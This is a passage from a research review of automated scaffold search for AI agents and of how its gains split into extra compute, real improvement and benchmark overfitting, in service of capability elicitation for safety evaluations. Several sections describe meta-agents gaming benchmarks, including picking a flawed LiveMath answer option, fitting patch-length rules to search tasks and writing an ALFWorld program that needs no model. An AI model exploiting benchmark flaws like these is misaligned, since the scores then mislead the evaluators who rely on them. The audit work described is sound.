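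The scaffold also helped other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, and two models from other companies gained 5 to 6 points. These tests used the same 89 tasks, so they don't show how well the scaffold works on new tasks. A scaffold optimised with one model may also not help another. *AutoSaddler* (2026) took scaffolds that searches had optimised with Opus 4.6 and ran them with Haiku 4.5 on the test tasks of GAIA2, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 30.2% with the one from Meta-Harness and 35.6% with the one from AutoSaddler's own search.

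Lin and colleagues found direct evidence that their search had missed a better design. The seed with only the evolved memory added solved 63.3% of the 30 hard tasks, while the full scaffold solved 53.3%. Several of the evolved parts made the agent check its work again, and together they used up too many steps on long tasks. The search had already produced the parts for a scaffold that used memory alone on the hard tasks and the full design on the others, which would have scored about 80% at these rates. That scaffold would also need some way to recognise a hard task, and the 80% estimate is biased upward because the combination was chosen after seeing the scores.

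The meta-agent's predictions help explain how it missed this. It correctly predicted about half of the tasks that became solvable after its edits, but only one in nine of those that its edits broke. When a meta-agent can rarely predict which tasks an edit will break, it has to find out by testing the edit, and each test uses up a round of the search.

### Self-Harness

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, went further in relying on the tested model alone. Each model improves its own scaffold in three steps:

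1. Collect failed runs and group them by what the benchmark's checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and what kind of mistake was involved.
2. Have the model propose several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures.
3. Test each edit on two sets of tasks. Accept it only if it raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither, then merge the accepted edits.

The third step is a regression test, which checks that a repair hasn't broken something else. The model sees failures only from the first set. Scores on the second set decide which edits are kept, so the search has used those tasks, although Zhang and colleagues call the set held-out. The table shows the scores on this second set before and after the search.

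| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine scores rose, but this is much less surprising given that the acceptance rule discards every edit that lowers either score. The smallest gain, for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, is one extra success in 66 attempts. The largest gains are well beyond chance. On AppWorld, where agents carry out errands across several simulated apps, GLM-5 went from 44.4% with the seed design to 85.0% over both sets of tasks, so testing it with the seed design alone would have missed almost half of what it could do.

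The edits behind these gains are often simple. MiniMax M2.5 wrote itself an instruction to create the required output file early and added a warning that appears after 50 tool messages. Qwen3.5 wrote itself an instruction not to repeat a failed command unchanged. On AppWorld, the useful changes made agents retrieve all the relevant data and signal correctly that they had finished. These repairs suggest that the models already had abilities that the minimal seed did not elicit.

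Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, tested a similar idea on text-based games. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote both its own scaffold and the procedure for rewriting it. With reasoning switched off during play, its scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four sets of moderately difficult games, with the same games used for search and scoring. Nothing helped on NetHack, a much harder game. Zhou attributes the limits of the method to the quality of the feedback and the ability of the fixed model. The NetHack result doesn't show which was responsible, because when the agent makes almost no progress, the meta-agent also has almost nothing to learn from. A person who knows NetHack well might still write a scaffold that works.

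### Stronger meta-agents and better records

Feedback and instructions strongly affect the best-found score, but the evidence is mixed on whether a stronger meta-agent raises it too. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as the meta-agent, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. The average gains they produced differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. The researchers scored each task before the meta-agent could learn from it, so reusing search tasks did not inflate the results. In one case, the smallest and largest models wrote nearly the same instructions.

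However, these meta-agents could edit only written procedures for the agent to follow and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memories. A small model may write good notes but still be bad at redesigning a program. *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also let the meta-agent write code that checks or corrects tool calls, and scored the winners on tasks not used in the search. On a test of function calling, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the largest and most reliable gains. On simulated customer service for a shop, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average.

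How a system organises its records may matter more than the choice among capable meta-agents. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising them, using five meta-agents. One gave the meta-agent the complete history, much as Meta-Harness does. The other also kept a graph that linked each observation to a hypothesis, the edit that tested it and the result, and revised the hypotheses as results came in. Every search tested eight candidates, and Qwen3.5-Plus attempted the tasks. The scores come from SWE-bench Verified tasks held out from the search.

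| Meta-agent | Complete history | History organised as a graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 63.0% |

With the complete history, the five meta-agents finished within 2.4 points of each other. An evaluator would have been wrong to take that agreement as a sign that Qwen3.5-Plus was near its maximum, because the graph raised every score, by up to 8.8 points, and moved Kimi K3 from last place to second. Shuffling the links between records lowered scores by 1.4 to 1.8 points, so the links themselves seem to have helped, not just the tidier format.

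This is compatible with the failure of summaries in the Meta-Harness experiment, because those summaries replaced the logs, while the graph was added to them. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also reports that raw logs worked better than heavily condensed ones. It adds that a meta-agent without a record of past edits tends to rediscover the same fixes.

Even with the same meta-agent and the same kind of feedback, the result of a single search can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues repeated their searches up to 16 times per method, using four different splits of the tasks. On the customer-service benchmark, where a task counted only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts, the starting scaffold scored 18.2%. The best single search with simple hill climbing, which keeps an edit if it raises the score, gained 23.0 points. On its least favourable split, the same method lowered the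 score by an average of 13.5 points. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* recommends spending a budget on several independent searches instead of one long one, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluator who wants to know how high a model can score.

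## Controlled comparisons with simpler uses of the same compute

A scaffold search runs an agent on the same tasks many times, so part of any improvement may come from the extra attempts. Results in *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) suggest that this part can be large. Fan and Huang recombined parts of four open-source coding agents and ran 65 scaffolds once each on 100 program-repair tasks. With one attempt per task, Pi, one of the original agents, solved 50 tasks, and the best new scaffold solved 52. Together, the 65 scaffolds solved 79, using 65 attempts per task. With ten attempts per task, the unchanged Pi solved 72, and another 55 attempts might have closed the rest of the gap.

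A fair test needs a baseline that uses the same compute without searching, for example by making repeated attempts with the seed design. If a search can't beat that baseline, an evaluator who wants a high lower bound should use the compute for repeated attempts instead. "The same compute" can mean the same number of designs, attempts per task, dollars or hours, and the result may depend on which one the researchers hold equal.

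### Sampling designs at random

El and colleagues compared meta-agents that saw all, some or none of their past designs. In every search, GPT-4o proposed the same number of designs, 30, for agents that ran on GPT-3.5. The meta-agent that saw none of its past designs was in effect sampling at random, so it serves as the baseline. The table gives the held-out scores on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best starting design | All past designs shown | Past designs ignored | Seven best shown |
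|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the meta-agent its full history improved scores by 3.2 points over the starting designs, while showing it none of its own work improved them by 6.9. Most of the difference comes from MGSM, where results also varied widely between searches, so there is only weak evidence that the full history does harm. There is stronger evidence that it doesn't help, since it didn't beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

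El and colleagues also found that the designs tended to solve the same questions. They measured this with cosine similarity, which they acknowledge is biased. Two agents that each solve 70% of the questions, with unrelated mistakes, already have a similarity of about 0.7. A second measure showed similar trends. Selecting the best designs as parents made the new designs more alike than random sampling did.

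The 90 designs from the three random-sampling searches together solved 95% of the MGSM questions in the search set, while the best design in each search averaged 56%. This gap seems to conflict with the similarity above, but 90 designs have 90 chances at every question, and El and colleagues don't report how many questions one design would solve if run 90 times. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 90 random guesses would include the right answer to almost every question.

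The designed agents also cost more per question than the starting ones. Only the searches that ignored past designs ever broke even, at about 15,000 questions, and only on DROP and MMLU. The expense matters more to a company deploying an agent than to a safety evaluator, who may be willing to pay for a higher score on a few hundred tasks.

### Majority votes

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, repeated the comparison with a newer model and added a baseline with no search. They had a model write 50 scaffolds independently and kept the one with the best score. They compared this baseline with Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate program that evolves code. Every scaffold ran GPT-4.1-nano on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used the 2024 problems for the search and held out the 2025 problems for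 testing.

After ten repeat tests, the random sampler's scaffold and ShinkaEvolve's were indistinguishable, and a run of one would beat a run of the other about half the time. Both, along with the scaffold from Meta Agent Search, lost to a plain majority vote over five or ten answers, which needs no search. The searches had scored each scaffold on only about 100 answers, and Gideoni and colleagues show that searches with scores this noisy mostly select lucky designs. When they retested the most promising fifth of the random designs more thoroughly before choosing, they found a scaffold about as good as a ten-answer vote.

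Their broader claim, that simple sampling rivals evolutionary search for programs in general, is disputed. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the simple baselines did worse than evolutionary systems in three other domains. Those domains did not involve agent scaffolds, so the findings do not contradict the AIME result, but the better method might depend on the kind of task.

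*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six automated design methods, including Meta Agent Search and AFlow, with self-consistency using five answers. The tests covered four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on science questions, advanced mathematics, software issues and web research. Self-consistency usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced mathematics, where automated designs clearly helped the two strongest models.

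AFlow beat self-consistency by 4.3 points in its original tests, which used older models and easier problems. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 of the workflows it produced with newer models. Seven of them only ran one prompt several times and combined the answers, which is a form of self-consistency, and four of those seven scored below the standard version.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

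The most direct test for coding agents comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method began with the same scaffold, whose only tool was a command line, and had five attempts per task:

- Parallel attempts: the agent tries the task five times independently, and one result is chosen at the end.
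- Sequential refinement: the agent tries five times in a row, reading a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. The scaffold stays the same.
- Shared scaffold search: the agent tries every task once per round, and a meta-agent then edits one scaffold for all the tasks. This is Agentic Harness Engineering without the part that looks up existing scaffolds elsewhere.
- Per-task scaffold search: a meta-agent edits the scaffold separately for each task after every attempt at it.

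In one set of runs, the agents had no access to the unit tests that decide whether a task is solved. The model itself picked the best parallel attempt, and the other methods had to improve without knowing whether they had succeeded. In another set, every method could use the test results. The table gives averages over the three models and two runs.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
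|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% | |
| Parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Shared scaffold search | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Per-task scaffold search | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the shared search did slightly worse than making no changes. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, apparently because the meta-agent relied on the model's mistaken judgments of its own work. Parallel attempts improved the scores of all three models.

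The pass@1 column makes parallel attempts look better than they are. Their 82.0% is really a pass@5 score, because it comes from using the tests to pick a winner among five tries. It is fairer to compare the shared search's 69.7% with 67.6% for a single attempt, and its 79.0% with 82.0% for five. The second gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with the search and 74.1% with parallel attempts. The two stronger models averaged 86.3% with the search and 86.0% with parallel attempts, so the search made no measurable difference for them.

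Sequential refinement with tests produced the highest pass@5, five points above independent attempts. An agent that knows its last attempt failed, and has a summary of what it did, can try something else. An attacker who can see whether an exploit worked could do the same, so this may be the most relevant simple baseline for a hacking test.

Unlike five attempts, which must be repeated for each task, a shared search runs once and produces a scaffold that could improve every later task. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a scaffold using ten more, and measured it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Their average was 63.2% both before and after. One task in 34 is worth 3 points, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also too few to tell whether the chosen scaffold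 was good or had scored well by luck.

The edits may explain why so little carried over. Most of the per-task edits recorded a fix for one task. In one per-task search, the agent had to recover a damaged database, but it destroyed the log file it needed by opening the database before making a backup. The meta-agent added a rule to back up the files first, and the next attempt passed. The shared search produced more general advice, such as creating the output file early, but some hard tasks stayed unsolved under both methods.

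### Larger gains on unfamiliar games

Wang and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was poorly suited to showing gains. The models already scored well on it, a command line was enough for most of the tasks they could solve, and the remaining failures seemed to come from limits in the models' reasoning. They therefore tried games, which leave more room for improvement, require agents to adapt to unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback during play.

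ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games in which the agent must work out both the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the squared ratio of a human's actions to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. The agents in the per-task search could edit their scaffolds while they played.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
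|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sequential refinement) | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, tools, written skills and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The full search improved both models' scores by about 80%. Part of the gain came from greater efficiency, which the scoring rule rewards heavily. The average number of levels completed, out of 7.3 per game, rose from 4.5 to 6.2 for Opus 4.8 and from 3.5 to 4.8 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

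One game shows how a new tool can help more than extra attempts. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols five pixels wide, but it misjudged their size and couldn't compare them reliably visually. When it could edit only its memory, it kept trying combinations and was still on the second level after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the exact pixels and another that compared symbols after rotating and reflecting them. It then won all six levels in 256 actions.

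The comparison matches game actions, but not total compute. Agents could reason and run their own tools without using up actions, and those with the full search ran tools more than 130 times per game on average. A short program that compares pixels takes little compute, so counting it would probably change little, but extra reasoning could take a lot.

EdgeBench, in which agents write programs that play complex computer games, had a stricter budget. Each method got 12 hours, including any time a meta-agent spent editing the scaffold. The per-task search raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, about 11% overall. It scored higher in seven of the ten model-game pairs. On NetHack, where Zhou's self-improving agent had made no progress, Opus 4.8 rose from 44.3 to 61.3, while GPT-5.4 fell from 50.4 to 49.0.

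The comparisons on both sets of games left out parallel attempts, the best method on Terminal-Bench when tests were unavailable. The searches also adapted to each game separately, so these gains don't contradict the shared scaffold's failure on new tasks.

### Small budgets and one search method

Five rounds is a short search. In the Meta-Harness run on Terminal-Bench 2, the useful idea came only in round 7. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Opus 4.6 and found much the same pattern. With ten attempts and access to the tests, the shared search solved 86.5% of tasks at least once and parallel attempts solved 88.7%. The per-task search solved 94.4%, about one task more than sequential refinement. On unseen tasks, the shared scaffold scored 63.0% and the starting scaffold 63.3%.

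Longer searches still helped in *Evo-Bench* (2026), where two meta-agents' scores kept rising as the limit grew from 10 rounds in 24 hours to 20 rounds in 48 hours. But to show that searching was the best use of the second day, the researchers would have to give repeated attempts the same extra time. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing methods more search tasks did not consistently improve their results.

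The small number of runs is a more serious weakness. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over two runs, which is too few to establish that the average gain is zero. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same search method produce a large gain in one search and lower scores on an unlucky split of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested only one shared search method, with one attempt per task in each round, where the original made at least two. The experiments with graphs of past edits suggest that a meta-agent with better records might do better, but they had no baseline of repeated attempts.

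The Terminal-Bench budgets leave out the compute used to edit scaffolds, and including it would make the search look slightly worse. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the overall finding and concludes that searching is worthwhile only if it uses far less compute than testing a large population of scaffolds.

### New successes and more frequent ones

A better scaffold may make an agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally, or it may make new tasks solvable. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. A scaffold that raised the 5% to 50% would make success in a single attempt ten times as likely, but would barely change the chance of at least one success in 128. If the chance is zero because the scaffold omits a fact the model needs, only a different scaffold will help, however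 many attempts the agent makes.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used this difference to examine scaffolds found by Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the meta-agent. They ran the starting and chosen scaffolds 64 or 128 times on each held-out task. When GPT-OSS-20B matched legal cases to criminal charges, the search raised its single-attempt score from 18.9% to 44.0%. With 64 attempts per case, the score rose only from 53% to 56%. The chosen scaffold solved seven cases that the starting one never solved, but failed on four that the starting one did solve. Across three searches on each of three benchmarks, the average gain always shrank as the number of attempts grew.

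Some gains remained when compute was held equal. One HotpotQA question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting scaffold's second search query only restated the question, so the model never saw the page about the producer in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. More runs of the starting scaffold, however many, would probably not have shown that the model could answer the question.

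Such cases were uncommon on HotpotQA's hard questions, where the chosen scaffolds solved at most one more of the 41 questions than the starting scaffold did over 128 attempts. On the hard AppWorld tasks, they solved four to six more of the 63 tasks. The starting scaffold matched the best of these results when Kim and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from medium to high, which requires no search.

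These results suggest trying repeated attempts first, with feedback if an attacker would have it, and searching over agent designs mainly when the scaffold may hide information from the model or lack a useful tool. If an attacker can easily make many attempts and recognise success, an agent that solves a task once in 100 tries is already dangerous, and a search that raises its success rate to 50% adds little to the estimate. The single-attempt score and a search that improves it matter much more if one failed break-in would alert the defenders.

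A matched-compute comparison can show which of two lower bounds is higher, but both can be far below the maximum. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a set of 588 questions about investors' trades, in which an agent had to find prices in long tables and calculate when each investor could have reached a profit target. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with self-consistency, and the largest clear gain from any automated design method was 6.0 points. The researchers also designed a scaffold by hand, in which the model extracted each investor's figures separately and ordinary code made the final comparison. GPT-5 scored 96.5% with this scaffold, at about the same cost as self-consistency. The researchers had an advantage because they had also written the task and knew how it divided into steps. But an evaluator who had tried only automated design and self-consistency would have underestimated GPT-5's maximum by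 more than 30 points.

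## Audits of where the gains come from

Repeated attempts with the seed design can show how much of a gain came from extra compute, but not whether the rest came from a better scaffold or from a trick that works only on one benchmark. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues published Harness-Delta Attribution, an audit method that estimates how much of the gain on the search set came from overfitting and how much from extra compute, leaving a remainder that may be real improvement.

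### How the audit splits a gain

An AI auditor builds one control version of the seed design and one of the scaffold the search chose, and a person checks both.

The compute-matched seed shows what extra compute would have achieved without a search. The auditor compares how many model calls or tokens the seed and the chosen scaffold use per task. If the chosen scaffold makes ten times as many calls, the auditor can run the seed ten times on each task and combine the results, for example by majority vote or pass@10. If the chosen scaffold uses no more compute than the seed, the seed needs no adjustment.

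To build the shortcut-free version, the auditor searches the chosen scaffold's code, prompts and logs for overfitting. Ding and colleagues define overfitting as exploiting a pattern specific to the benchmark or search set instead of getting better at the intended task. For example, a scaffold might contain a table of answers or a threshold fitted to the benchmark's statistics. The auditor disables each such mechanism with the smallest edit that works and keeps everything else.

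The three parts of the gain are then

*O* (overfitting) = score(chosen scaffold) − score(shortcut-free version),

*T* (extra compute) = score(compute-matched seed) − score(seed),

*G* (remainder) = score(shortcut-free version) − score(compute-matched seed).

They add up to the difference between the chosen scaffold and the seed.

In one case, Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by 27.1 points on 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 13 more tasks solved. The chosen scaffold warned the model to trim any patch that added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful patches on the search tasks had been short. Disabling this rule lost three tasks, so overfitting accounts for 23% of the gain. The scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the seed scaffold. The seed had been scored with two attempts per task, and giving it a third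 solved three more tasks, so the extra calls account for another 23%. The other seven tasks, or 54%, came from changes that would be useful in any repository, such as telling the model when a command had failed to modify any file.

### Large differences between benchmarks

Ding and colleagues audited 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search framework. The combinations covered 11 models, four benchmarks and three frameworks: Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of written instructions. The gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25. In those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute explained 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. These averages differ widely between benchmarks.

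| Benchmark | Results | Overfitting | Extra compute | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Thirteen of the 21 results come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, so the 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and isn't a general rate for scaffold search.

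All three frameworks found a flaw in LiveMath. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is right every time. Meta-Harness wrote code to pick it without calling the model, SkillOpt made it the default answer, and Agentic Harness Engineering added an instruction about it to the prompt. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is always right there too. With the scaffold from Meta-Harness, the smallest model got all 53 right but only 31% of the others. The held-out questions could not expose the trick because they came from the same flawed source.

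Any candidate that picked the flawed option on LiveMath gained so many points that a real but modest improvement in mathematical reasoning would have been hard to notice. The near-zero remainder therefore doesn't show that the models were near their maximum.

On CREATE, the scoring rule rewards longer lists of valid answers, so the searches mostly produced scaffolds that made more model calls. One scaffold made 20 calls per question. For one of the three models, the seed beat the scaffold the search had chosen when both used the same amount of compute.

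SWE-bench left by far the largest remainder, perhaps because there are fewer such tricks for repairing real software. But two of the models whose entire gain fell into the remainder did worse on held-out tasks with the chosen scaffold than with the seed. They had gained only four and six tasks out of 48 on the search set.

### A perfect score without the model

The most extreme result came with Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has under a billion parameters. In ALFWorld, an agent has 50 steps to complete a chore, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. With the seed design, the model completed none of the 50 search games. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the meta-agent, then expanded the scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503. The new scaffold completed all 50 games without calling the model.

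The 503 lines are an ordinary program for playing ALFWorld. It extracts the object and the destination from the task description by matching fixed sentence patterns. A table lists the likely locations of 47 kinds of object, so the program looks for a tomato on the countertop or the dining table. Further rules send it to the microwave to heat an object, the sink to clean one and the fridge to cool one. At each step the program picks one of the actions that the simulator allows, and if it starts repeating the same actions, another routine breaks the loop.

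This program also completed 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which Ding and colleagues had designed to include a new type of room and three types of chore absent from the search games. One of the new chores was cooling an object. The program had a rule for this, although no game shown to the meta-agent involved cooling. The rule probably came from Opus 4.8's prior knowledge, since ALFWorld is a well-known benchmark.

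The score would still have been 93.3% if Ding and colleagues had replaced Qwen3.5-0.8B with a random text generator. It measures the program and Opus 4.8, which wrote it, and contains no information about the tested model. Testing on held-out games did not reveal this, but running the scaffold with the model switched off would have revealed it immediately.

Qwen3.5-2B also ended up with a scaffold that made no model calls. The scaffolds for larger models called the models but supplied much the same rules through prompts and code. With those scaffolds, it is harder to tell how much of the score comes from the model.

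### Crediting the model or the scaffold

A scaffold that makes no model calls can still be evidence of what a model can do if that model wrote it. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash write a program for each of 16 one-player text games and revise it up to 256 times using feedback from the game. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870 without calling any model. Gemini-2.5-Flash earned 0.673 when it chose each move itself, so testing it only as a player would have underestimated what it could achieve. The much stronger GPT-5.2 earned 0.844 as a player at its high reasoning setting.

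With most scaffolds, performance depends on both the scaffold and the model, and researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by running several models in several scaffolds. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
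|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by at most 5 points. By the study's calculation, scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models. That ratio would be much lower if the comparison included a weak model, because the three models chosen were already close together on a coding leaderboard. The changes in ranking are more informative for an evaluator. Each model came first in a different one of the three scaffolds, although some of the leads are too small to trust.

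Broader samples show gains split more evenly between scaffold and model. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, concludes that picking the best scaffold gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates separate abilities for models and scaffolds from 112 model-scaffold combinations. Its estimates for models have a correlation of 0.974 with results from a single fixed scaffold, but this was not a demanding test because the average model had run in only about three scaffolds.

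Parra and Xie (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, propose returning important decisions from the scaffold to the model, so that the score reflects the model's own choices. This suits a comparison between models, but in a safety test it could hide a danger, since an attacker would let the scaffold make any decision that the model makes badly.

### Tests on new tasks and new models

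The audits also tested whether gains carry over to tasks outside the search set. Ding and colleagues found that, excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight. When they chose the scaffold by its score on a separate validation set, the held-out score rose in 10 of 16 cases and fell in six. Earlier, Wang and colleagues found an average held-out gain of exactly zero on Terminal-Bench.

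Searches that restrict what the meta-agent may write have done better. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and held out the other 450. GPT-5.4 did every job, including editing the scaffold. Its main rule rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. Each piece of advice must also state when it applies, in terms an agent could check on an unfamiliar task.

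Zhang and colleagues added two further parts to the search, one at a time. In one, the agent reports where the scaffold hindered it after a failure, and the meta-agent uses only the claims that the logs support. In the other, each round edits tools and written guidance separately, then merges the changes that work.

| Version | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed design | 54.0% | 51.6% |
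| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban and agent's reports | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Ban, reports and separate editing | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The ban alone produced more than twice the gain on unseen tasks that Agentic Harness Engineering did, with nearly the same score on the search tasks. Adding the agent's reports then raised the search score by 4 points but lowered the unseen score by 2.6, so the change would have looked like progress to someone who checked only the search score.

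The final gain of 8.8 points on unseen tasks is about 40 extra repairs, which is hard to attribute to chance. The finished scaffold also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.2% to 73.6% on the same 450 tasks, with no further search. However, both sets of tasks come from the same 12 software projects, and the seed had only a command line. These results show that a search can find improvements that hold within one benchmark, but not how far those improvements extend beyond it.

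In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains carried over to tasks and models not used in the search. Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving a scaffold for the model LongCat-2.0 on three tasks that involve making software run faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. The gain was 0.03 when GPT-5.5 replaced LongCat-2.0 in the scaffold, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

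The edits gave the agent general advice, telling it to work out what the scoring program rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing. On one task, the agent switched from Python to C after the reminder to try a larger change, and the switch raised its score from about 0.37 to 0.68. General advice can produce a gain that depends on the kind of task, because agents need the advice more often on some tasks than on others.

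Searching over several benchmarks at once should discourage narrow tricks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), four models rewrote their own 49-line scaffolds using tasks from five benchmarks in different fields. On held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points, the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash's gain was within the margin of error, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. Luna had written code that shortened long conversations by deleting old messages, including the user's requests. This made its runs longer, but Luna misidentified the cause and deleted even more.

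GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold gained 12.5 points on average on five benchmarks that the search had not used. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The seed scaffold had passed every command's output to the model in full, and a broad search of the benchmark's documents could return tens of millions of characters, far more than the model can accept. Truncating long outputs fixed this. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. The fix was useful wherever the fault occurred, but an evaluator can't tell from the average how often it will occur elsewhere.

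In *RRSI*, Google researchers (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested restrictions like those in HarnessCompass across benchmarks. They had a critic reject benchmark-specific edits before testing, limited the number of edits per round and removed parts that had stopped helping. Their scaffold for Opus 4.8 gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where they ran the search, and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. In engineering design, the gain was 4.9 points on the search benchmark and 4.3 on a new one. Four earlier methods, including Meta-Harness, kept little of their gains on new benchmarks of office work, and several scored below the seed.

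*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains for all six new models to which a scaffold was moved, averaging 9.8 points on Terminal-Bench. The test used only 18 held-out tasks, so one task is worth 5.6 points.

### What the audit can miss

An audit can remove only the shortcuts that the auditor finds, so Ding and colleagues treat their figure for overfitting as a lower bound and the rest of the gain as an upper bound on real improvement. This caution is necessary for the two SWE-bench scaffolds that did worse on held-out tasks, because the rest of their gain may include hidden overfitting or luck. The audit doesn't measure the optimizer's curse separately, and its significance test doesn't correct for it.

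The share of the gain attributed to extra compute depends on how the auditor combines repeated attempts. A majority vote can discard a correct answer that pass@10 would count. The published percentages also subtract the share due to overfitting before assigning any to extra compute. If disabling the shortcuts removes the whole gain, extra compute is credited with 0%, even if ten runs of the seed would have produced much of the same gain. The 14% average for extra compute may therefore be too low.

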